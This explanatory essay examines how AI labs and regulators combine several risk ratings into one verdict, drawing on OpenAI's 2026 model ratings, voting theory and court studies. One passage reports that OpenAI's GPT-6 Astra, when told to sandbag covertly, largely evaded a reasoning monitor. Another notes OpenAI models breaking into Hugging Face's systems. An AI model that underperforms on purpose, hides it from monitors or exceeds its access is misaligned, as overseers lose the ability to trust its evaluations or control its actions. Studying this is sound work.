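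OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms, and its chair makes any final decision on the committee's behalf. Because one person settles the committee's answer, it avoids the voting puzzle of the three officials, whose majority votes on each criterion conflicted with their majority vote on the verdict. The committee only advises, however. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can act without the committee's participation. A safety committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

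When the committee checks safeguards, it considers the model's level of capability, the harm that could follow, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI assigns no weights to these factors. To pass, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that without a stated level of assurance this "isn't much of a commitment". If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

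### Astra's cybersecurity rating

OpenAI applied these rules to four notable models in the second half of 2026:

| Model | Released | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical | High | High |

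The first Critical rating took less than a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. Without waiting for a firm finding, the company tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. A later section explains the logic of acting on "cannot rule out".

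Version 2 requires more for a model that is actually Critical. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the document contains no such standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. The pause was also a response to an incident in July, in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced the Critical rating four days later. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" already counts as Critical and whether the controls it introduced in August count as the missing standard.

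OpenAI also announced in August that it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. No third version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with a more detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The conclusion was based on several kinds of evidence, some of which counted much more than the rest.

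Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark in which models build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI distrusted this result because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different one from its training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. These tests show great skill, but they give the model a known flaw to start from, while the Critical threshold concerns finding unknown ones.

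Expert-led trials came much closer to the threshold and were probably decisive. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, asked it to break in, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, in less than two days for the browser and within 12 hours for the operating system. It first broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, then adapted the attack to the official release.

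Two named targets do not clearly count as "many hardened real-world critical systems". The outside evidence was also mixed. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone reading the threshold strictly could have used these results to argue for a rating of High.

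OpenAI did not explain how it weighed Irregular's result against its own, and under a holistic judgment it did not have to. It chose the more cautious answer, which delayed a product and committed the company to expensive safeguards. The rating is therefore hard to see as self-serving, although calling a model "Critical" is also a way to advertise its power.

Outsiders could not repeat the trials that mattered most because OpenAI withheld the product names, configurations and methods. It had a good reason, since some systems might still be vulnerable. A researcher with access to the model could run the public benchmarks, but OpenAI trusted those tests least.

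### Astra's other ratings

For biology, OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known threat. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. But Astra had refused to answer many questions, and OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating it. Without that adjustment, Astra would have exceeded the threshold on only two tests. OpenAI also suspected that two of the three tests Astra passed had become too easy to be informative.

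This doesn't make the High rating wrong. OpenAI had no rule that three passes out of four meant yes, and it also had evidence from earlier laboratory studies and outside testers. But the tally depends on how missing information is scored, and a company that wanted a lower rating could have defended scoring it the opposite way.

OpenAI judged that Astra did not reach the Critical level for biology, because it fell short on all four tests of more advanced design skills. The company had introduced three of these tests for Astra and retired two older ones. It called the new thresholds preliminary and based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For one of the three, it also used a statistical baseline. The new tests use unpublished laboratory data, so a model cannot have memorised the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the result.

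In assessing self-improvement, OpenAI put more weight on realistic tasks than on exam questions. One test used 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved more than three-quarters of them, but OpenAI still placed this result below its indicative threshold for High. Other tests covered writing code for the company's own chips and improving small AI models. Outsiders don't have the bugs or the chips, so they could repeat only part of this testing.

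The High threshold for self-improvement is also about how much faster every researcher works, which a debugging score does not measure. Someone at OpenAI had to decide what score on a set of bugs corresponds to a good assistant for the whole staff, and that decision may matter more than the score itself.

A finding that a model falls below a risk threshold is weaker than a finding that it has reached one, because a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, but can't fake a working attack on a browser. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one test and none on another. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on the first test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. The company did not find that Astra had sandbagged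 its real evaluations, but the findings that it was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement rest partly on the assumption that it was trying to do well.

### Two models, two ratings

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol together on 17 November. It gave them the same ratings for cybersecurity and biology, but only Astra reached High for self-improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that reached that level.

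OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This is a modest improvement on "the totality of available evidence" because readers can see which tests were meant to count, although the card does not give the weight of each test.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI for admitting the High rating instead of dodging it. But the admission may have created few new obligations. Under version 2, the only safeguard listed for High self-improvement is a set of security controls, which Astra's cybersecurity and biology ratings already required. OpenAI did add monitoring and alignment checks beyond that listed safeguard. It would be more informative to see how the company rates a model when a yes would stop its release.

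### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's framework is structured similarly, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels that mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For advanced AI research abilities, it also does this before large-scale internal use. Flynn and colleagues describe "holistic assessments" that end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Like OpenAI, they give no rule for the crucial step from the assessment to the decision.

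OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on lower levels of risk. OpenAI removed its Low and Medium ratings in version 2 of its framework because they had played no part in its operations. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. More levels would help outsiders, because "below High" covers everything from a harmless model to one that narrowly missed High. Mowshowitz regretted the loss of OpenAI's old scale for much the same reason.

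Anthropic has relied on staff opinion for one of its hardest ratings. In early 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, Anthropic reported that the model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer be used to rule this out. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, based mainly on an internal survey in which none of the 16 respondents thought that better tools could turn it into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

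In a survey, a company can ask about the threshold directly, which is an advantage over OpenAI's debugging test. The respondents also knew the work and had used the model. But they were employees judging their own company's product, and there were only 16 of them. Even if one in six of all staff had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have included none of the dissenters about 5% of the time. An outsider could not repeat the survey, because only people who work at Anthropic know what an entry-level researcher there does.

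## Rules for combining several ratings into one verdict

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Commission all use holistic judgment to turn the ratings into a verdict. Many explicit rules exist for doing this, and most fit on one line. In the table, rᵢ is the rating on criterion i, tᵢ the pass mark for that criterion, wᵢ its weight (the weights add up to 1), n the number of criteria and T the cut-off on the overall score.

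| Rule | The answer is yes if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass (conjunctive) | rᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i | One low rating means no |
| Any may pass (disjunctive) | rᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one i | One high rating means yes |
| At least k of n | rᵢ ≥ tᵢ for k or more criteria | Passes count, margins don't |
| Equal-weight average | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n ≥ T | High ratings offset low ones |
| Weighted average | w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ ≥ T | The same, at rates the weights fix |
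| First decisive criterion | the first criterion, in a fixed order, with a clearly high or clearly low rating has a high one | Later criteria matter only if earlier ones are unclear |
| Outranking | the criteria with rᵢ ≥ tᵢ carry enough total weight, and no rating is far below its mark | A weighted majority, with vetoes |

The first two rules are the extreme cases of "at least k of n", with k = n and k = 1. An equal-weight average is a weighted average in which every weight is 1/n, so an official who takes a simple average is still choosing weights. In the first-decisive rule, the order of the criteria determines how much each one influences the verdict, as weights do in an average. That rule also needs a default answer for cases in which no criterion is decisive.

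### Three models and eight outcomes

Suppose a regulator rates three invented models from 0 to 10 on four criteria. "Modalities" means the kinds of input and output a model can handle.

| Model | Compute | Benchmarks | Reach | Modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 10 | 9 |

A is powerful and little used, C is weak and hugely popular, and B is middling at everything. The models that the regulator designates depend on the rule:

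| Rule | Designated |
|---|---|
| At least 4 on every criterion | B |
| At least 5 on three criteria | B |
| Equal-weight average of 5.5 or more | C |
| Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, average of 5.5 or more | A |
| Any rating of 9 or more | A and C |
| Criteria rated 5 or more carry at least 60% of those same weights | A and B |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, average of 5 or more | B and C |
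| At least 5 on two criteria | A, B and C |
| At least 6 on every criterion | None |

Equal weights give the three models averages of 5, 5 and 6, while weights that favour compute and benchmarks give 7.1, 5 and 3.9. An official could plausibly defend any of the rules in the table, yet together they produce all eight possible combinations of yes and no verdicts for the three models.

The first-decisive rule depends just as much on the order in which the official checks the criteria. Suppose a rating of 7 or more means yes and a rating of 3 or less means no. An official who checks compute first will say yes to A and no to C. Starting with reach reverses both answers. B has no decisive rating, whichever comes first.

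By design, no model in the example rates at least as high as another on all four criteria. If one did, any rule in the table that produced a yes for the lower-rated model would also produce a yes for the higher-rated one. The choice of rule therefore matters little for a frontier model that rates high on every criterion, but it matters a great deal for models with uneven ratings, which are the most likely to need a decision under Annex XIII.

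One sensible way to choose a rule is to ask how the harm would come about. If each criterion describes a separate route to disaster, meeting any one should be enough, which is roughly the logic of the "or" in OpenAI's thresholds. If the harm needs several conditions together, such as a dangerous skill and public access to it, then all the criteria must be met. Averaging suits criteria that are imperfect signs of the same thing, or harms that add up. The Annex XIII list contains criteria of each kind, so no simple rule fits the whole list very well.

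### Sorting by outranking

Mousseau, Slowinski and Zielniewicz, in *ELECTRE TRI 2.0a*, a software manual, accept averaging where the criteria are fairly alike and full compensation is tolerable. Their own method, which analysts have used for loan applications and medical diagnosis, limits compensation by comparing each case with a fixed profile that marks the boundary between two classes. It goes like this:

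1. Set the boundary profile, for example 5 on every criterion.
2. Add up the weights of the criteria on which the case is at least as good as the profile.
3. Check whether that total reaches a required majority, usually written λ.
4. Check that no rating falls so far below the profile that it triggers a veto.

With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and λ = 0.6, A scores 0.8, B 1.0 and C 0.2, so A and B pass. If a rating four or more points below the profile triggers a veto, A fails, because its reach rating of 1 is exactly four points below. It would be strange for designation to exempt a very capable model because few people use it yet. A veto makes more sense in a review of safeguards, where one very poor safeguard should probably make the whole set fail.

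Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, describe two versions of the last step. In the stricter version, a case passes only if it outranks the profile. In the more lenient one, it passes unless the profile strictly outranks it. With the veto in force, neither case A nor the profile outranks the other, so A fails the strict version and passes the lenient one. A's ratings are the same in both versions, which differ only in how they treat an unclear comparison.

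The full method also replaces sharp cutoffs on each criterion with gradual ones. In a worked example with three equally weighted criteria, Bouyssou and colleagues set one profile at 8, 7 and 5. A rating one point below the profile still counts as meeting it, two points below counts as missing it, and four points below is a veto. With λ at 0.6, ratings of 7, 6 and 2 pass because their overall support is two-thirds. If the third rating drops to 1.5, they fail, because that rating is now close enough to a veto to cut the support to a half.

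The example also has a second boundary profile, and its weights and thresholds together are equivalent to a list of 12 minimum profiles. A case passes if it matches or beats any one of these profiles on every criterion. Simpler rules can also be written as such lists. For example, "at least 5 on three of four criteria" is the same as four minimum profiles, one for each criterion that the case may fail. A regulator who dislikes publishing weights could publish the list instead, which companies might find easier to check.

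### Words have an order but no distances

Officials often rate in words. "Low", "medium" and "high" form an *ordinal scale*, which means that they come in an order but the gaps between them have no fixed size. Nobody knows whether the step from medium to high is as big as the step from low to medium. An average needs to know, so somebody has to assign numbers to the words. Say that model D rates high on one criterion and low on another, while E rates medium on both:

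| Numbers for low, medium and high | D's average | E's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 |

All three sets of numbers preserve the order of the words, but one produces a tie, one a win for D and one a win for E. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, objects that such numbers "have no meaning beyond stipulation".

Criteria with real units have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a model with 100 million users scores 10 for reach. If points rise in proportion to users, a model with one million users scores 0.1. If a single user scores 0 and each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, it scores 7.5. Either scale is defensible, and the choice between them could easily affect the total more than whether reach has a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

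Rules that only check pass marks use the order of the ratings, not the distances between them. So does the median, the middle rating when all the ratings are put in order. With an odd number of criteria, the median reaches a cut-off exactly when more than half of the ratings do, so a median rule for Annex XIII's seven criteria would require at least four ratings to reach the cut-off. These rules treat a 9 and a 5 the same when the pass mark is 5, which loses useful information if the distances between ratings are meaningful.

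### Counting the same fact twice

Criteria on a list also overlap, as Posner complained of the salary factors. Overlap can change the verdict from an average even when the models stay the same. Suppose "benchmarks" is split into coding, mathematics and reasoning, and each of the three models gets its old benchmark rating on all three new criteria. The equal-weight averages over the six criteria become 6 for A, 5 for B and 5 for C, so a cut-off of 5.5 catches only A, where it used to catch only C.

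Three of the seven criteria in Annex XIII (parameters, data and compute) measure the size of the training run, so with equal weights, size would account for about 43% of the score. Merging the three into one criterion would cut this to 20%. Counting the criteria that pass has the same weakness, but exact duplicates don't change the verdict under a rule that requires every criterion to pass, or one that requires at least one to pass.

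AI benchmarks are especially likely to overlap in what they measure. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that benchmark performance often has few underlying dimensions, sometimes nearly one. Ten benchmarks may then amount to little more than one criterion.

Correlation alone does not prove double counting. Skill at hacking and skill at biology tend to rise together as models improve, but they threaten different people in different ways, and a model with both is more dangerous than a model with one. Parameter count and compute, by contrast, matter mainly as signs of the same capability, so weighting both risks double counting. A second criterion deserves separate weight only if it would still matter to an official who already knew what both criteria indicate.

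### How errors build up

Ratings are sometimes wrong, and the combination rule determines what happens to the mistakes. Suppose there are five criteria and an official judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A case that truly meets all five passes an all-must-pass test with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Other rules behave very differently:

| Rule | Chance of a yes if the case meets all five | Chance of a yes if it meets none |
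|---|---|---|
| All five must pass | 59% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 99% | 0.9% |
| Any one may pass | 99.999% | 41% |

OpenAI's test for which risks to track has five criteria, and a risk must meet them all. If staff judged each criterion correctly 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, the company would leave out 41% of the risks that belong on its list. To reduce that to 10%, staff would have to be right about 98% of the time on each criterion. The 90% figure is hypothetical, and OpenAI can reconsider a risk it has wrongly left out, but requiring every criterion still biases the test towards tracking too few risks. A rule that requires only one of several criteria is biased towards tracking too many, and it produces more false alarms as legislators add criteria.

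Counting passes looks best in the table partly because the table contains only easy cases. When a case truly meets exactly three of the five criteria, the three-of-five rule gives the wrong answer about 22% of the time.

The errors may not be independent either. If one mistake spoils every rating, the official gets all five right or all five wrong, and each rule gives the right answer 90% of the time. That is better than the all-must-pass rule does with independent errors, but worse than the 99% for three-of-five. A model that deliberately underperforms on every test would cause this kind of shared error, so spreading the decision over many tests would give much less protection than it does when errors are independent.

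Averaging partly cancels independent errors, but as Boyer-Kassem notes, a single wrong rating always changes the average. If the official had rated C's reach 7 instead of 10, C's average would have fallen from 6 to 5.25, below the cut-off. With a pass mark of 5 for reach, the same mistake would have made no difference, because both ratings pass.

### An impossibility result for criteria

The rule discussed so far applies to each model separately. A regulator with limited staff may also want to rank models to decide which to investigate first. With an unweighted list, an obvious method is to place one model above another if it does better on more criteria. This method can't rank A, B and C, because every pair ties two to two.

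Even with an odd number of criteria, majority rule can rank the options in a circle, which is worse than a tie. Gordienko and colleagues compared three language models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so no model came out on top. They found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of measures, so this shows that cycles are easy to find, not that a typical comparison has one.

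Averaging each model's rank across the criteria always gives an ordering, but adding another model can reverse the order of two already on the list. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a list of 15 models tested on world history, Claude 3 Opus dropped from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's results had changed. They found reversals like this in 44 of 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that voting systems cannot avoid all such trouble. In 1986, Arrow and Raynaud, in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, took up the corresponding industrial problem, that of ranking many options by criteria that may conflict or have no common measure. The translation is simple: as Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, explain, one reads "criterion" for "voter" and "option" for "candidate".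 Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to scientists who choose between theories by accuracy, simplicity and similar virtues. In terms of criteria, its four conditions are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule must work however the criteria happen to rank the options.
- **Weak Pareto:** an option that is better on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two options depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
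- **Non-dictatorship:** no criterion settles the overall order every time it separates two options.

With three or more options and at least two criteria, no rule that always produces a consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions. Majority comparison can produce a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Averaging ranks violates independence because adding or removing one option can change the order of two others. Ranking by one criterion and using the others only to break ties violates non-dictatorship because the first criterion decides every comparison in which it isn't tied.

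Some people would accept a dictator, meaning one criterion that overrides all the others. Okasha considers a strict empiricist who ranks theories by their fit with the data and turns to simplicity only when two theories fit equally well. One objection is that somebody still has to decide which criteria come third and fourth. Another is that data contain errors, and a theory that fits every error predicts badly. Benchmark scores also contain errors, so a regulator who let a one-point difference override everything else would often be acting on chance.

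The theorem requires at least three options, but a decision about whether to designate one model has only two, yes and no. Okasha points out that majority rule satisfies all the conditions when there are only two options. Fixed pass marks also let an official judge each model without comparing it with others. The theorem therefore matters more for priority lists and for any legal standard that compares a model with its competitors, such as "the most advanced models" in the AI Act.

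### Ways out

The independence condition keeps irrelevant options from affecting the verdict, but it also prevents the rule from using how much better one option is than another. Most replies to the theorem start by allowing the rule to use that information.

Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who replaced rankings with numerical ratings. The differences between ratings on each criterion must be meaningful, and the rule must also be able to compare criteria, for example by treating two points of reach as worth one point on benchmarks. Weights supply that comparison, and a weighted average with meaningful weights satisfies all four conditions when those conditions are applied to ratings instead of rankings. A later section explains how analysts obtain such weights.

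A weaker kind of comparison is sometimes enough. If every criterion has a true zero and no negative values, as compute and user numbers do, an official can compare percentage changes and multiply the criteria together. The ranking is then the same whether the official counts users individually or in millions. Okasha's example is Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. In risk assessment, however, a zero on any criterion would make the whole product zero, regardless of the other ratings. Many criteria also have no such scale. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, a reply to critics, Okasha (2015) agrees that the escape from Arrow's theorem works for some choices and not for others. It does not seem to work for a criterion like the "quality" of a data set.

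Verbal grades can also provide enough information. According to Michael Morreau's *Arrow's Theorem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions when those conditions are applied to grades. But the grades must mean the same thing throughout. If the standard for "high" varies too freely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. This requirement is demanding for AI criteria. OpenAI ties "High" in both biology and cybersecurity to severe harm, which gives the two ratings something in common. It is much harder to say what would make a high parameter count equivalent to a high number of users.

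Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, instead challenges the assumption of an unrestricted domain, which is that any combination of rankings can occur. Some criteria cannot produce every ranking. If one theory is simpler than another, for example, no new experiment will reverse that. With seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain contains more than two billion combinations of rankings, but Morreau finds that at most 511 can occur in a toy model of science. However, Morreau also proves a related impossibility result that requires much less variety, and the toy model has enough for it to apply.

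Boyer-Kassem defends the broad domain on the practical ground that people want a rule they can reuse for new cases and criteria. That defence seems stronger for regulators than for scientists, because although the parameter count of an existing model is fixed, the law must also cover models that nobody has built yet.

Majority comparison is guaranteed to give a consistent ranking if the number of criteria is odd and the models can be arranged in a line so that, on every criterion, results get steadily worse on either side of that criterion's best model. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found that 1,426 of them (41%) allowed such an arrangement in all 57 subjects. A regulator could run the same check before relying on a majority of criteria.

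The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists who share the same criteria can weigh them differently without any of them being irrational. Okasha concludes that richer ratings avoid the impossibility but lead back to Kuhn's position, with many acceptable rules and no neutral way to choose among them. The eight outcomes for A, B and C are a small example of this.

Infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy eight reasonable conditions, so Boyer-Kassem adds a ninth, which limits how far a mistaken or exaggerated grade can distort the ranking. No rule fully satisfies the ninth condition. If it applies only to pairs of options on which the criteria pull in opposite directions, only Majority Judgment satisfies all nine. This rule ranks options by their median grade and breaks ties using the grades around the median.

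Majority Judgment still needs weights. In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 gives Ptolemy's theory two grades of Good and one of Fair. Copernicus's theory gets Very Good for simplicity, Good for accuracy and Bad for consistency with the physics of the day. Both theories have a median of Good, and Ptolemy's wins the tie because its grades are closer together. Doubling the weight of simplicity makes Copernicus's theory win.

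A few exaggerated ratings have little effect on the median, which makes it attractive for choosing theories but awkward for judging danger. A model rated extreme on three of seven criteria and low on the other four has a median rating of low.

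## How people use unweighted lists in practice

People who decide by an unweighted list rarely state which combination rule they used, and they may not know. Researchers can roughly infer the rule from past decisions if the deciders rated each criterion separately before giving a verdict. American trademark cases are unusually well suited to this. A company that sues over a rival's brand name must show that the name is likely to confuse consumers about who makes the goods, and judges use a list of factors to answer that yes-or-no question.

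In trademark cases, each federal appeals court has its own list of six to thirteen factors. Nearly all the lists include the similarity of the two names or logos (the "marks"), how closely related the goods are, evidence that consumers have actually been confused, the strength of the plaintiff's mark, and whether the defendant meant to confuse people. Judges routinely say that no single factor decides the case.

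### What decided 192 trademark cases

Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, tested that announcement. Beebe searched two legal databases for trial-court opinions from 2000 to 2004 and found 1,252 candidates, of which 364 made real use of a list. Removing six opinions that appeals courts had reversed, along with counterfeiting and similar cases, where nearly every factor points the same way, left 331 opinions.

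For each factor, Beebe recorded whether the judge had counted it for the plaintiff or the defendant, called it neutral or irrelevant, left it for trial, or skipped it. This was fairly easy because most judges go through the list heading by heading, and on average they skipped fewer than 10% of the factors. But Beebe did all the coding alone, so no second reader could catch mistakes.

Most of the analysis covers 192 opinions that followed either a trial without a jury or a request for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop using the name while the case continues. Plaintiffs won 102 of them, so someone who always guessed "plaintiff" would have been right 53% of the time. Someone who knew only whether the judge had found the marks similar would have been right 90% of the time, and adding the closeness of the goods raises this to 96%. The best sequence of five questions reaches 97%:

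| Question, in order | Opinions settled | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Did the judge fail to find the marks similar? | 71 | Defendant in all 71 |
| If not, did the defendant intend to confuse? | 65 | Plaintiff in all 65 |
| If not, was there evidence of actual confusion? | 21 | Plaintiff in all 21 |
| If not, were the goods too far apart? | 13 | Defendant in 12 |
| If not, was the plaintiff's mark strong? | 12 | Plaintiff in 11 |
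| None of these | 10 | Defendant in 6 |

The average case takes only 2.2 questions to decide. This is close to the first-decisive-criterion rule in the previous section, except that each question can settle the case in only one direction. Plaintiffs won only when judges found the marks similar, but judges also found them similar in 19 of the 90 cases that plaintiffs lost. A finding of bad intent was nearly sufficient for a plaintiff to win: plaintiffs won 65 of the 67 cases with such a finding, and another 37 without one. Beebe concludes that the test is a balancing test in theory, but "in practice, it is a complex of per se rules".

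The 97% is somewhat inflated because Beebe chose the order of questions that best fitted these 192 opinions and then tested it on the same opinions. It would probably do a little worse on new ones. The questions also use the judges' own ratings, not independent facts about the marks. Beebe cautions that judges probably did not work through the factors in this order, and that the verdict may have influenced the ratings as much as the ratings influenced the verdict.

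### Factors that fall in line

Beebe calls this influence "stampeding", meaning that a few factors determine the result and the judge then rates the others to match. Beebe measured it by subtracting the share of factors that did not favour the plaintiff from the share that did, so +1 means every factor favoured the plaintiff and −1 means none did. The average was 0.72 when plaintiffs won and −0.46 when they lost. With eight factors, that is roughly seven to one in favour of winning plaintiffs, but only about six to two against losing ones.

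Bad intent seems to have had the most influence. In 49 opinions the judge found both bad intent and actual confusion, and in 34 of those every factor on the list favoured the plaintiff.

Beebe explains this with a theory that the legal scholar Dan Simon and colleagues call coherence-based reasoning. On this theory, people facing mixed considerations gradually come to see those on one side as stronger and those on the other as weaker, until the choice feels easy. The shift happens while they are deciding, so it differs from inventing reasons afterwards. A later section describes the experiments.

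The factors may also favour the same side for reasons other than judges' psychology. A company that deliberately imitates a rival will tend to choose a similar name for similar goods, so the factors would agree even if the judge were impartial. Many factors also overlap. In opinions that rated both the closeness of the goods and the similarity of the shops selling them, judges gave the two factors the same rating 74% of the time. Plaintiffs seldom sue without a few factors in their favour, which may be why defendants' victories look less one-sided.

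The best evidence for stampeding therefore comes from factors that judges could interpret to favor either side. Several courts ask whether the plaintiff is likely to "bridge the gap" by expanding into the defendant's market. In 44 opinions the judge called this factor irrelevant, which is usually a neutral finding. But in 20 of those the judge still counted it for the plaintiff, reasoning that the two companies already competed and there was no gap to bridge. The quality of the defendant's goods is an even more flexible factor, because either finding can count for the plaintiff. Worse goods may damage the plaintiff's reputation, and equally good ones may make consumers more likely to confuse the two.

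Experience with these cases does not clearly fix the problem. Judges in the Second Circuit, which includes New York and produced almost a third of the opinions, stampeded less than others when they found for plaintiffs. But the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and also hears many of these cases, had one of the higher stampeding scores.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

Beebe's sequence of questions is one way to summarise a set of decisions. A more common method is *regression*, which assumes that people add up weighted ratings and then finds the weights that best reproduce their verdicts. A researcher enters each past case as a row of numbers, such as 1 for a factor that favoured a yes and 0 for one that did not, followed by the verdict. A computer then adjusts the weights until the formula gives high probabilities of a yes to the cases that ended in one and low probabilities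 to the rest. For yes-or-no verdicts the usual formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of a yes, xᵢ is the rating on factor i, and bᵢ is its inferred weight. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Raising the rating on factor i by one point multiplies the odds by e to the power bᵢ. If a factor's weight is zero, its rating doesn't help predict the answer once the other ratings are known.

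Regression worked badly on the trademark opinions, and none of the regressions Beebe tried classified them as well as the two simplest questions did. No plaintiff won without similar marks, so increasing the weight on similarity always improved the fit, and the estimate never settled on a finite value. The core factors also rose and fell together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Regression assumes that strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, but judges apparently treated a lack of similarity as decisive against the plaintiff.

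Ten opinions by one judge are also weaker evidence of how judges in general decide than ten opinions by ten judges, because they partly reflect one person's habits. Dhami and Belton (2016), in *Statistical analyses of court decisions*, therefore recommend models that account for which judge and court each case came from.

A regression that fits past verdicts well can still mislead about what people care about. If every past case rates high on some criterion, the regression cannot estimate that criterion's weight, even though a low rating might well change the verdict. Inferred weights describe patterns in past cases, so they may predict verdicts on new kinds of cases poorly.

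### Four decades of fair use

Copyright law is a useful comparison because its list is short and has not changed since 1978. American judges decide whether an unauthorised use of a work is "fair" by considering the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978-2005* (Beebe, 2008) analysed 306 opinions, and Beebe later extended the count to 579 opinions through 2019.

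Of the four fair use factors, market effect correlated most closely with the outcome. Among opinions that reached a definite answer and survived any appeal, judges found no fair use in 166 of the 169 where market effect weighed against fair use, and found fair use in 145 of the 154 where it favored fair use. But judges often use this factor to sum up the other three, which accounts for part of the correlation.

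Cases in which the factors disagree are more informative about their weights. Purpose and market effect pointed in opposite directions in only 44 of the 579 opinions. The verdict followed market effect in half of these and purpose in 36%, and the judge left the question for trial in the rest. This suggests that market effect counts for somewhat more, but the result is much weaker than the 96% match in the previous paragraph.

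Regression works better here and shows how much each finding changes the odds of fair use. Under the purpose factor, a court may find that a use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it gives the original a new purpose or meaning, as a parody does. In a case with none of the findings in the model, the estimated chance of fair use is about 43%. A finding that the use was noncommercial, alone, multiplies the odds by 3.2 and raises the chance to 71%. A finding that it was transformative, alone, multiplies the odds by 91 and raises the chance to 99%. Yet a use can be fair without being transformative. Of the 118 definite fair-use verdicts after a leading 1994 Supreme Court case, 43 lacked a clear finding that the use was transformative.

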